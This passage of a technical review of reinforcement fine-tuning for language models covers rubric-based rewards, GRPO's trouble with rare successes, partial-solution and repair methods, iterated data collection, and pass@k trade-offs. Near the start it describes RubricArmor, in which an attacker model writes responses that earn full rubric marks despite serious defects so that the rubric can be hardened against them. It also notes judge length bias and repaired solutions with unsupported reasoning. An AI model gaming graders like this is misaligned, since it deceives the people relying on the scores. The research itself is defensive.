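Their method, RubricArmor, uses a language model as an attacker, which tries to write a response that gets full marks but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The revision is kept only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds, and each accepted rubric becomes the target of the next attack.

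Zhang and colleagues improve a rubric by comparing excellent responses. RubricArmor instead uses bad responses that the rubric wrongly scores as excellent. This kind of error did the most damage in the example where the best and worst 1% traded places. Getting such responses doesn't require thousands of draws from the base policy, because a model can write them on request.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods with the same language model writing the rubrics. Across nine sets of preference pairs, accuracy at identifying the preferred response, with ties counted as half correct, was 77.1% with RubricArmor's rubrics, 74.0% with those from Zhang and colleagues' method, and 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method did worse than the direct rubrics on three of the nine sets, including the one for safety.

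Writing out the bad response was important. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and was 72.8% when it wrote responses that satisfied the rubric without trying to make them bad. The method still relies on a language model to confirm each defect, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three policies on 2,000 prompts from real users. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of instruction following, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, both with and without a correction for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rubrics from Zhang and colleagues' method raised the uncorrected win rate from 27.7% to 40.0%, but the corrected one only from 28.9% to 31.9%. RubricArmor reached 39.6% uncorrected and 33.6% corrected. Much of the uncorrected gain for this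 policy therefore came from longer responses. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues' method raised both win rates by about seven points, so almost none of the gain came from length.

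## How does rarity slow reinforcement fine-tuning?

Training can stall even when the reward scores every response correctly, because the algorithm can only reinforce responses that the policy has written. This is clearest in mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

Many trainers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt and compares each rollout with its group. A rollout with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

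$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by $s$.

Suppose one of 16 rollouts is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct rollout has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all 16 are correct. A KL penalty would still change the policy, but only by pulling it back towards the base policy.

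If each rollout is correct with probability $p$, the share of groups that contain both correct and wrong rollouts is $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. For groups of 16:

| Success rate $p$ | Groups with a signal | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 10,008 |

For rare successes, the last column is close to $1/p$, the average number of draws needed for one correct response. Larger groups don't lower this number. At $p=0.001$, a group of 64 contains a success 6.2% of the time, but it uses four times as many rollouts as a group of 16, so getting one useful group takes 1,032 rollouts on average.

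Useful groups take fewer rollouts to find once the policy starts to learn. If every useful group doubled the success rate, a policy that started at 0.001 would need about 2,070 rollouts to pass 50%, and nearly half of them would come before the first success. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on a single hard problem. The reward often stayed at zero until the model succeeded once by chance, and then rose quickly.

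GRPO also slows learning from rare successes because, to keep training stable, it limits how far each round of updates can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its old value. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that a token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while the limit has no effect on a token at 0.9. Raising the limit to 1.28 increased the system's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36% to 38%.

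### Graded rewards

A reward model gives different scores to different responses, so a group of poor responses still produces a gradient. If one career list in a thousand is excellent, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain none, and in those groups the policy only learns which ordinary lists score higher.

If better lists differ from ordinary ones in degree, learning to write slightly better lists makes excellent ones more common. But if excellent lists take a different approach, the policy may learn to improve the usual approach instead. This is how the policy in Shang and colleagues' model got stuck on a decent response.

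Dividing by $s$ also hides how small the differences in score are. Sixteen lists that score between 3.00 and 3.04 produce advantages as large as sixteen lists whose scores are spread in the same way between 1 and 9. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.04, the policy learns mostly from noise.

### When the base policy never succeeds

Researchers have designed several methods for training on rare rewards. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests three of them on a synthetic task that the base policy never solved. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten paths of ten nodes leading out from a centre. The model must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint and earns a reward only if the whole path is correct. The task needs no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to adjust.

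In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained with five rollouts per prompt. As expected, ordinary training with Dr. GRPO never solved the task. The three other methods also had a success rate of zero.

The first, VinePPO, is designed to identify which reasoning steps helped. It samples three continuations from before each step and three from after it, then sets the step's reward to the change in success rate. When every continuation fails, every change is zero, so this reward is no denser than the original one.

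Rewarding Progress also scores individual steps, but it samples the continuations from a separate policy, the prover. The default prover, which takes the best of four attempts by the starting model, never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two other provers, built from models that could solve about 65% and about 85% of the hard problems. About half of the steps received non-zero credit with the weaker prover, and about 60% with the stronger one. The trained model still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained.

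The last method, best-of-$N$-aware fine-tuning, rewards the policy for getting at least one correct response in $N$ attempts, which should encourage variety. On an easier version of the task, which ordinary training can solve, this method also produced repetitive text. A stronger KL penalty early in training prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh blame the large weights that wrong responses receive when failure is almost certain. But in their printed formula, only the weight on correct responses grows without limit. With their setting of $N=8$, the weight on wrong responses stays between 7 and 8 at any failure rate. The problem is more likely that every update makes the sampled responses less probable without making a correct one more probable.

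All four methods, including ordinary training, worked on a small graph with three paths of three nodes, which the base model solved about 20% of the time. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. The methods can make better use of occasional successes, but they don't work without any.

Changing the training problems did work. When half of the problems had five paths of five nodes, Dr. GRPO eventually learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs too. The choice of easier problem was important:

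| Easier problems in the mixture | Result on the hard problems |
|---|---|
| Five paths of five nodes | Learned |
| Two paths of five nodes | Not learned: the model often explored only two paths |
| Five paths of two nodes | Not learned: the model looked up the answer and never backtracked |
| Equal shares of all three | Learned |

The successful mixtures gave the model practice in following a path to its end, then going back and trying another. Based on the last row, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, so that a trainer does not have to guess which ones will help.

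The easier and harder tasks were closely related. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs already solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs, so the harder task mostly requires following the same procedure for longer. A hard mathematics problem may require an idea that no easier problem in the collection teaches. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one model on one task, and they leave open whether the result holds for mathematics or programming.

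### Do easier problems help in mathematics?

Qu and colleagues found that adding easier mathematics problems to the training set can make hard ones harder to learn. They selected 256 problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, and trained the model on different mixtures of these and easy problems, which it solved about 30% of the time. In some runs, they also gave the model partial solutions to the hard problems during training, but all the results below come from tests without them. AIME and HMMT are competitions whose problems were not in the training set.

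| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
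| Hard, with partial solutions, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The base policy solved only 0.6% of these problems on its first attempt, so they were very hard for it, but not impossible like the large graphs. If every hard problem had that success rate, about 4.5% of the training groups of eight attempts would contain a success. This explains why training on the hard problems alone worked at all.

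An easy problem with a 30% success rate gives a training signal in 94% of groups of eight responses. At the start of training on an equal mixture of easy and hard problems, about 95% of the useful groups would therefore come from the easy ones. Qu and colleagues attribute the slower progress to ray interference, in which training improves what the policy already does well and the resulting changes interfere with learning other tasks. Some of the drop with 1,000 easy problems may be due to dilution, since the hard problems then make up only a fifth of the training set.

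The effect of adding an easy problem to training seems to depend on its similarity to the hard one, not just on dilution. In an experiment that paired a hard problem with an easy one, a similar easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, while an unrelated one made it much slower than training on the hard problem alone. The model solved both easy problems about equally often at the start. This fits the graph results, where easier problems helped only if they taught the procedure that the hard ones needed. It also counts against mixing in every available problem when the trainer mainly wants progress on the hardest ones. A trainer who cares more about ordinary competition problems might still choose the mixture, which raised the AIME score by 12 points over training on the hard problems alone.

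Qu and colleagues also tried to increase variety without changing the problems. They tested a bonus for more random token choices and a looser limit on probability increases. Both made the model's output much more random, but the model solved few additional hard problems. Rewarding at least one success in $k$ attempts made results worse. These findings agree with the graph experiments, even though the model occasionally succeeded on the hard mathematics problems.

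### Where to spend the rollouts

A trainer can discard groups that provide no training signal. *DAPO* does this with dynamic sampling, which draws 16 rollouts for each prompt, drops groups that are all correct or all wrong, and tries new prompts until the remaining groups fill a batch. The method needs only reference answers. Adding it to a system with several other improvements raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change.

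If half of all groups have no signal, dynamic sampling needs twice as many rollouts to fill a batch. Generation may take less than twice as long, because a few very long responses take up much of the time. *DAPO* reports that training reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

Filtering helps mainly by keeping the batch full of problems that the policy sometimes solves. At a success rate of 0.001, it discards 98.4% of groups of 16 responses. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for this bias towards problems of middling difficulty. Meir and colleagues' Reset and Discard has a similar bias towards easy prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts, but this only helps once a correct response has been sampled.

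*Reinforce-Ada* instead proposes giving hard prompts more rollouts. *Knapsack RL* (2025) treats this as a packing problem, in which each combination of a prompt and a number of rollouts requires some compute and has an expected value. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate and divides a fixed number of rollouts among the prompts to reduce noise in the gradient.

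*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of four rollouts for an easy question and 12 for a hard one, instead of eight for each. If the success rate is 50% on the easy question and 5% on the hard one, the chance of a signal from the hard question rises from 34% to 46%, while the chance from the easy one falls from 99% to 88%. The expected number of useful groups hardly changes, but more of them come from the hard question.

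If the hard question's success rate is 0.1%, 12 rollouts raise its chance of a signal only from 0.8% to 1.2%. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 rollouts. This may be why *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead gives fewer rollouts to prompts that repeatedly produce no signal. Reallocating a few rollouts makes sense for a problem the policy solves once in 20 attempts, but very little sense for one it solves once in a thousand.

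### Repairing failed attempts

When a group contains no success, a trainer can try to turn one of its failures into a correct solution. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with the reference answer but without a worked solution. It starts from about 14,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on 46.6% of them, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base did so on 25.8%. Problems with 32 failures can still have success rates of up to about 9%, so further sampling would solve some of them.

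The method takes the first 80% of a failed response and represents each token by its embedding, the list of numbers that the model receives as input. It adjusts these numbers over ten steps to make the reference answer more probable and the original ending less probable. Another term keeps the text fluent, and each adjustment moves an embedding towards that of a real token. The model then writes a new ending from the altered opening. If the final answer is correct, the method converts the altered opening back into tokens and adds the whole solution to the group.

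With the smaller model, about 40% of the problems without a success gave at least one correct ending. Guo and colleagues then trained both models on only their own unsolved problems and measured the average share of problems solved within 32 attempts on four mathematics tests:

| | Before training | GRPO, 8 rollouts | GRPO, 16 rollouts | LatentRevise, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 46.7% | 44.8% | 50.7% | 53.5% |
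| Larger model | 64.4% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| Training time, smaller model | – | 5.8 hours | 9.6 hours | 7.2 hours |

For the smaller model, repair worked better than doubling the rollouts and took less time. The larger model ended less than a point above its starting level on this measure, though its first-attempt accuracy rose from 18.2% to 22.6%. In separate runs on the full problem set, repair raised the larger model's accuracy within 32 attempts to 71.3%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training with 16 rollouts.

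The tests provide no reference answers, so these gains do not depend on continued help. But the model does need reference answers during training. Without the training term that makes the reference answer more probable, the smaller model scored 39.6% instead of 53.5%, which is worse than it scored before training.

The method alters the opening until the known answer becomes likely and then checks only the final answer, so a response can pass even if its reasoning doesn't support its conclusion. Guo and colleagues report that the repaired solutions often reconsider an earlier mistake, but they don't measure how many contain valid reasoning throughout.

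### Starting from part of a solution

Including part of a solution in the prompt can make a rare success common. Suppose a problem requires two ideas, and the policy finds each with a probability of one in 30. It solves the problem once in 900 attempts, so only 1.8% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If the prompt supplies the first idea, the success rate rises to one in 30, and 42% of groups contain a success. Once the policy has learned the second idea reliably, it also solves the original problem about once in 30 attempts, because it only has to find the first idea by chance.

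Qu and colleagues took their partial solutions from the openings of human-written solutions. For each hard problem, they tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one from which the base policy reached the correct answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained on equal numbers of hard problems with and without the openings, and told the model to continue from the text provided. The algorithm never trained the model to reproduce the human text.

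As the table of mixtures shows, partial solutions raised the share of hard problems solved within 16 attempts from 32.9% to 42.5%. They helped most when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems, and in that case first-attempt accuracy on the hard problems rose from 2.2% to 14.0%. The benefit on new problems was smaller. In the same comparison, the AIME score did not change and the HMMT score rose by 3.4 points, about one problem out of 30.

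The human solutions were useful as starting points, but training the model to imitate them in full reduced its AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%. The resulting model solved only 2.0% of the hard problems on the first attempt.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, use the model's own rare successes instead of human solutions. Their method, PrefixRL, samples the base policy on each problem until it finds one correct solution. It then cuts that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trains on the three partial versions along with the original problem. The trainer has to search for a correct solution only once per problem and can use it throughout training. Checking solutions still requires a reference answer.

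The PrefixRL experiments used 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained beforehand on examples of long reasoning, had failed 512 times in a row. The strongest alternative first trained the model to imitate solutions found by an initial search, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the original problems with half as much computing, counting the initial search, and its final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher. On AIME 2025, its first-attempt accuracy was 12 points higher than the alternative's. PrefixRL worked about as well for Llama with partial solutions from a Qwen model as with Llama's own.

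A theorem in the paper suggests that the initial search is worthwhile because, if it takes up to $R$ attempts per problem, the number of updates needed afterwards grows with $\log R$ instead of $R$. Going from a thousand attempts to a million would therefore only double the updates, although the million attempts would still have to be made first. The theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm and assumes that some setting of the model's weights can reproduce all the solutions found.

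In both studies, the gains persisted without the partial solutions. Setlur and colleagues found this even when they trained only on problems with partial solutions. Accuracy rose first on problems with partial solutions about as long as those in training, then on problems with shorter ones, and eventually on problems with none. This took many more training steps when the partial solutions in training were very long.

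Qu and colleagues argue that the skill carries over because the model revisits the supplied steps as it reasons, and so reaches points it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase the partial solution. The model then solved more problems when given a partial solution and fewer when working without one.

Setlur and colleagues think that a change in the model's internal representations also contributes. In one of their tests, the partial solutions often mentioned one theorem, but during training the model used that theorem less often and adopted a method that had appeared in fewer than 2% of its responses. Its answers to the original problem changed in the same way, although it never attempted that problem without a partial solution during training. This suggests that the model was not just learning to copy the approach it had been shown.

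### Rewarding the steps of an expert solution

The methods so far all need at least one correct final answer, whether from luck, repair or a partial solution. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement by comparing each step with an expert's. They divide an expert solution into steps, show the model the problem and the steps so far, and ask it to reason privately and then write the next step. The reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's:

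$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the amount of matching text and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The private reasoning does not count, so the model can reach the expert's step in its own way.

Comparing the text of a model's attempt with an expert's solution gives different scores to different wrong attempts, but it measures wording rather than correctness. If the expert writes "multiply both sides by 4" and the model mistakenly writes "multiply both sides by 2", a character-by-character comparison gives a score of 0.96 out of 1. A valid step that takes a different approach could score much lower.

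Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. They report the average score on four sets of mathematics problems, which the model had to solve without any expert steps:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Imitation of R1's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5% |
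| Rollouts from partial solutions, starting near the end and moving back | 26.6% |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | 27.6% |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning, then final-answer rewards | 28.3% |

The improvement is modest. The average includes results from a single attempt at small tests, where one more correct answer can add over three points. On the three tests that Deng and colleagues also repeated 32 times, the method's average gain over the untrained model was only 1.5 points. Without the filter that discarded groups with nearly equal similarity scores, the average in the table was 24.7%, about the same as no training.

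The method did better on software faults. Trained on 5,000 expert demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, split into 134,000 steps, a 7-billion-parameter coding model fixed 8.6% of the faults, up from 3.2%. The same starting model trained by imitation fixed 4.2%, but it learned from different demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

Supervised Reinforcement Learning doesn't need the policy to find the answer even once, but it requires the most outside help because someone must supply complete expert solutions that divide into clear steps. Deng and colleagues add that the model must already follow instructions well enough to produce sensible attempts.

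The career prompt has no reference answer to guide a repair. A trainer could start rollouts from the first half of an excellent list, but would need a reward model or a person to judge the completed lists. The trainer could instead use step-wise rewards, comparing each new idea with the next one on the careers adviser's list, but the model would then lose points for a good idea that the adviser happened not to choose.

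## Does training make excellent responses more likely?

Repairs, partial solutions and expert steps all rely on help from outside the policy. Training might reduce the number of samples needed to get an excellent response without such help. Each round would make better responses more common, so trainers could collect responses that were once rare, use them to train the next reward model, and start the next round with a better policy.

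Suppose a trainer draws ten responses to each prompt, keeps the best, and trains the policy until a single draw is as good as the best of ten used to be. The best of ten draws from this new policy is as good as the best of 100 from the base policy, and a third round reaches the best of 1,000:

| Policy | Draws so far, per prompt | Average rank in the base policy's output | Share of responses in the base policy's top 0.1% | KL divergence from the base policy, in nats |
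|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0 |
| After round 1 | 10 | 90.9% | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| After round 2 | 20 | 99.0% | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| After round 3 | 30 | 99.9% | 63% | 5.9 |

The trainer has drawn 30 responses per prompt instead of 1,000, and every later response is sampled at the higher level. By the same arithmetic, nine rounds would reach the level of the best of a billion responses.

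The example assumes that the policy learns each round perfectly. If each round gains only as much as best-of-5, three rounds reach the best of 125. The example also assumes an accurate scorer. If rewards follow a bell curve and the same scorer picks the winners in every round, with a correlation of 0.7 between its scores and true quality, the final policy improves by 3.2 standard deviations in score but only 2.3 in quality.

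The policy must also keep producing varied lists. If it learns to repeat the list that won the first round, the next ten draws will all be that list, and its rank will stay at about 91% no matter how many rounds follow.

Finally, at every level of quality, some responses must score higher than others. If one career list in a million meets the adviser's standard and all others count equally as failures, ten draws for each of 5,000 prompts will probably contain no success. The rounds can help only if the scorer ranks slightly better failures above worse ones, and if those small improvements lead towards the standard.

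### Repeated collection in practice

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies to score highly on the first. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second scored the policies lower than the first did. Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a lack of data on high-scoring responses.

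To remedy this, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policy so far, mixed these comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected comparisons using several policy snapshots at once.

A controlled experiment compared two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's data compared only ordinary responses, while the second's was split evenly among comparisons of ordinary responses, responses chosen by rejection sampling, and responses from the later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment can't separate the effect of repeated rounds from that of rejection sampling, but it shows that better responses improved the training data without increasing the number of comparisons.

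Better responses were also harder to judge. The final reward model, trained on all the data, matched the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of ordinary pairs, 70% of pairs from rejection sampling and 67% of pairs from the later policies. Repeated collection supplies the examples from the tail that Zhang and colleagues want, but the reward model was still least accurate at ranking them.

When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers test the model's safety, the crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data never showed what an excellent answer to a sensitive request looked like. Many early policies then answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

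The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated data collection as effective but slow and expensive. Companies with many users can spread that cost over a product's life. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, they gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare responses, trained reward models, and rebuilt the rejection-sampling data before training the next policy.

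Seven of the eight publicly released versions raised user engagement in seven-day tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Over the project, the model's instruction-following rate rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. Repeated sampling was only part of the process, since annotators also rewrote poor responses and the team added features such as image generation. Engagement may also differ from quality, and the results do not measure how often the model wrote an excellent response.

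Similar loops exist for tasks that a program can check. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one for a model that operates computer interfaces. The latest version of the model generates the attempts for the next round. Attempts that pass a check go into the fine-tuning data, and the rest go into an earlier stage of training.

### How training can lose the best response

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues prove that training can make the best responses much less likely while the average reward rises at every step. This can happen even if the base policy produces one in every six samples.

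As an invented example for the career prompt, suppose the base policy writes one excellent list (reward 1) one time in six and one decent list (reward 0.9) half the time. The remaining third of the time, it writes one of thousands of poor lists (reward 0). The average reward starts at 0.62. In Shang and colleagues' simple policy gradient model, common responses gain faster than rare ones with similar rewards, so the decent list's logit initially rises 2.2 times as fast as the excellent list's.

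Each poor list is so rare that its logit hardly changes. The decent list therefore gains probability and all the others lose it, including the excellent list. By the time the average reward has reached 0.90, the excellent list's probability has fallen from one in six to about one in 420, and its logit is rising about 270 times more slowly than at the start. If the decent list's reward were 0.95 instead, the excellent list's probability would fall to about one in 58 million before recovering.

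Shang and colleagues showed that a response that starts out rare can stay rare for a long time. In this example, training makes an initially common response rare. The scorer makes no mistakes and the calculation uses exact gradients, so neither a bad reward model nor unlucky sampling causes the drop.

The theorem makes this precise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall from the maximum reward that the trainer will accept, up to 1/64. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt and a base coverage coefficient of at most 6. If $T$ is the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ for good and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, then at some step $t$ before $T$

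$$C(\pi_t)=e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})},\qquad T=\Omega\!\left(\frac{C(\pi_t)}{\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

$\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors", and $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". Cutting the acceptable shortfall to a quarter doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the number of draws needed to see a best response at the worst point. Best-of-$N$ on the base policy would find a best response with 95% probability in 17 draws.

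A KL penalty does not prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and under a weak penalty the best response can still disappear. In the invented example, the policy is only 0.67 nats from the base policy when the excellent list is at its rarest. A policy that wrote only the excellent list would be 1.8 nats away, so its penalty would be larger. The divergence is an average over what the policy now writes, so responses it has stopped writing barely affect it.

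This is a constructed case with one prompt, and the proof treats each response as a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens. It shows that good coverage at the start does not guarantee efficient training. Huang and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex settings, but the theorem does not establish how often it occurs in language models.

### Resetting the reference policy

Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong but to measure it from the most recent policy instead of the base policy. Each stage aims at a modest change:

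$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new policy then becomes the reference for the next stage. If the trainer solves every stage exactly, the probability of the best responses never falls. In the career example with $\beta=1$, the probability of the excellent list rises from 17% to 22% after one stage, 50% after eleven and 87% after thirty.

Eleven stages at $\beta=1$, with the reference reset between stages, lead to the same policy as the exact solution of a single problem at $\beta=1/11$. Each short stage keeps the policy close to its reference, where the gradients are informative, and the small improvements add up.

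Real training solves each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, then on most prompts the policies still write the best responses at least half as often as the base policy does. For eleven stages and a coverage coefficient of 6, the proof requires each stage to end within about six millionths of a nat of its target. For a simplified form of PPO, a standard policy gradient method, the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the shortfall $\varepsilon$ takes eight times as many steps. This growth is steep, but much slower than exponential.

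Common practice is far from these conditions. Huang and colleagues note that trainers often take only one to four gradient steps per stage, and many use no penalty or a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiment provides some evidence for resets on real text, but they did not measure whether resets preserved rare responses.

### Do trained models solve new problems?

Bai and colleagues had already asked whether training teaches a model new skills or focuses it on a subset of what it already does. Their reward scores rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Reweighting a bell curve would produce the same pattern. They suggested that this pattern might be a sign that training only refocuses existing behaviour.

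Pass@k gives a more direct test. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models from 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models solved more when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at $k=128$.

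They also followed one run of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

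The first 150 steps brought most of the gain on new problems and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 3.2 points on new problems but lowered the score at 256 attempts by another 4.4. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on the test problems and three slightly below, so moderate training does not always cause this loss.

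On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, only the base model solved four and only the trained version solved one.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess and read its correct responses to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could classify. This is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in programming problems, where guesses rarely pass the tests.

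In their other experiments, increasing the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 helped a little at large $k$. A KL penalty with a fixed reference left first-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, which fits the argument that such a penalty does not protect coverage. A model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every $k$. Imitation therefore extended what the model could do, at least within the number of attempts tested.

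### What a crossover means

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossing curves by a polarization of success rates, in which training makes some problems nearly certain and others less likely. Suppose the base policy solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
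| Average success in one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average success in 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |
| Draws per success, easier problem | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Draws per success, harder problem | 50 | 1,000 |
| Coverage coefficient | 27 | 501 |

Training nearly triples the average accuracy but makes the coverage coefficient 19 times worse. A trainer who needs a correct solution to the harder problem must now draw many more samples to get one, though the trained policy would still find it eventually.

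*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that some such loss always occurs, given two assumptions. It writes the change in pass@k as

$$\Delta_k=-k\int_0^1(1-p)^{k-1}\,G(p)\,dp$$

where $G(p)$ is the increase in the share of prompts with a success rate of at most $p$. For large $k$, the factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is close to zero unless $p$ is below about $1/k$, so only the hardest prompts matter. The first assumption implies that training must lose ground on some prompt, and the second places that loss on the prompt with the lowest success rate. The base model then wins once $k$ is large enough.

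The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption. If training raises the success rate on the hardest prompt even slightly, the trained model can stay ahead at every $k$. So the theorem leaves open the main question for real models, whether training helps or harms performance on the hardest problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) similarly treats a crossover as a sign that training has moved success from some prompts to others, rather than as evidence of a ceiling set by the base model.

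### Gains hidden by losses

A model can gain new solutions during training even as its average falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

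Luck accounts for some of this movement. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256, even without training in between. A second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, is therefore more informative. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256.

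A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these groups of failures. Here each failure received a reward of −1 with no group average subtracted, so the updates shifted probability from the sampled wrong answers to other answers. Penalizing wrong answers didn't help Prakash and Buvanesh on their graph problems, but their base model had no measurable chance of success, whereas the mathematics model probably had correct solutions at low probability.

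Chen and colleagues conclude that most updates in ordinary training do nothing to improve pass@256. They reason that if a problem yields one success in eight rollouts, 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it, and further practice only narrows the range of solutions. This is slightly overstated, because a problem with a success rate of 0.5% yields a success in eight rollouts about 4% of the time, yet there is still a 28% chance that 256 attempts would all fail.

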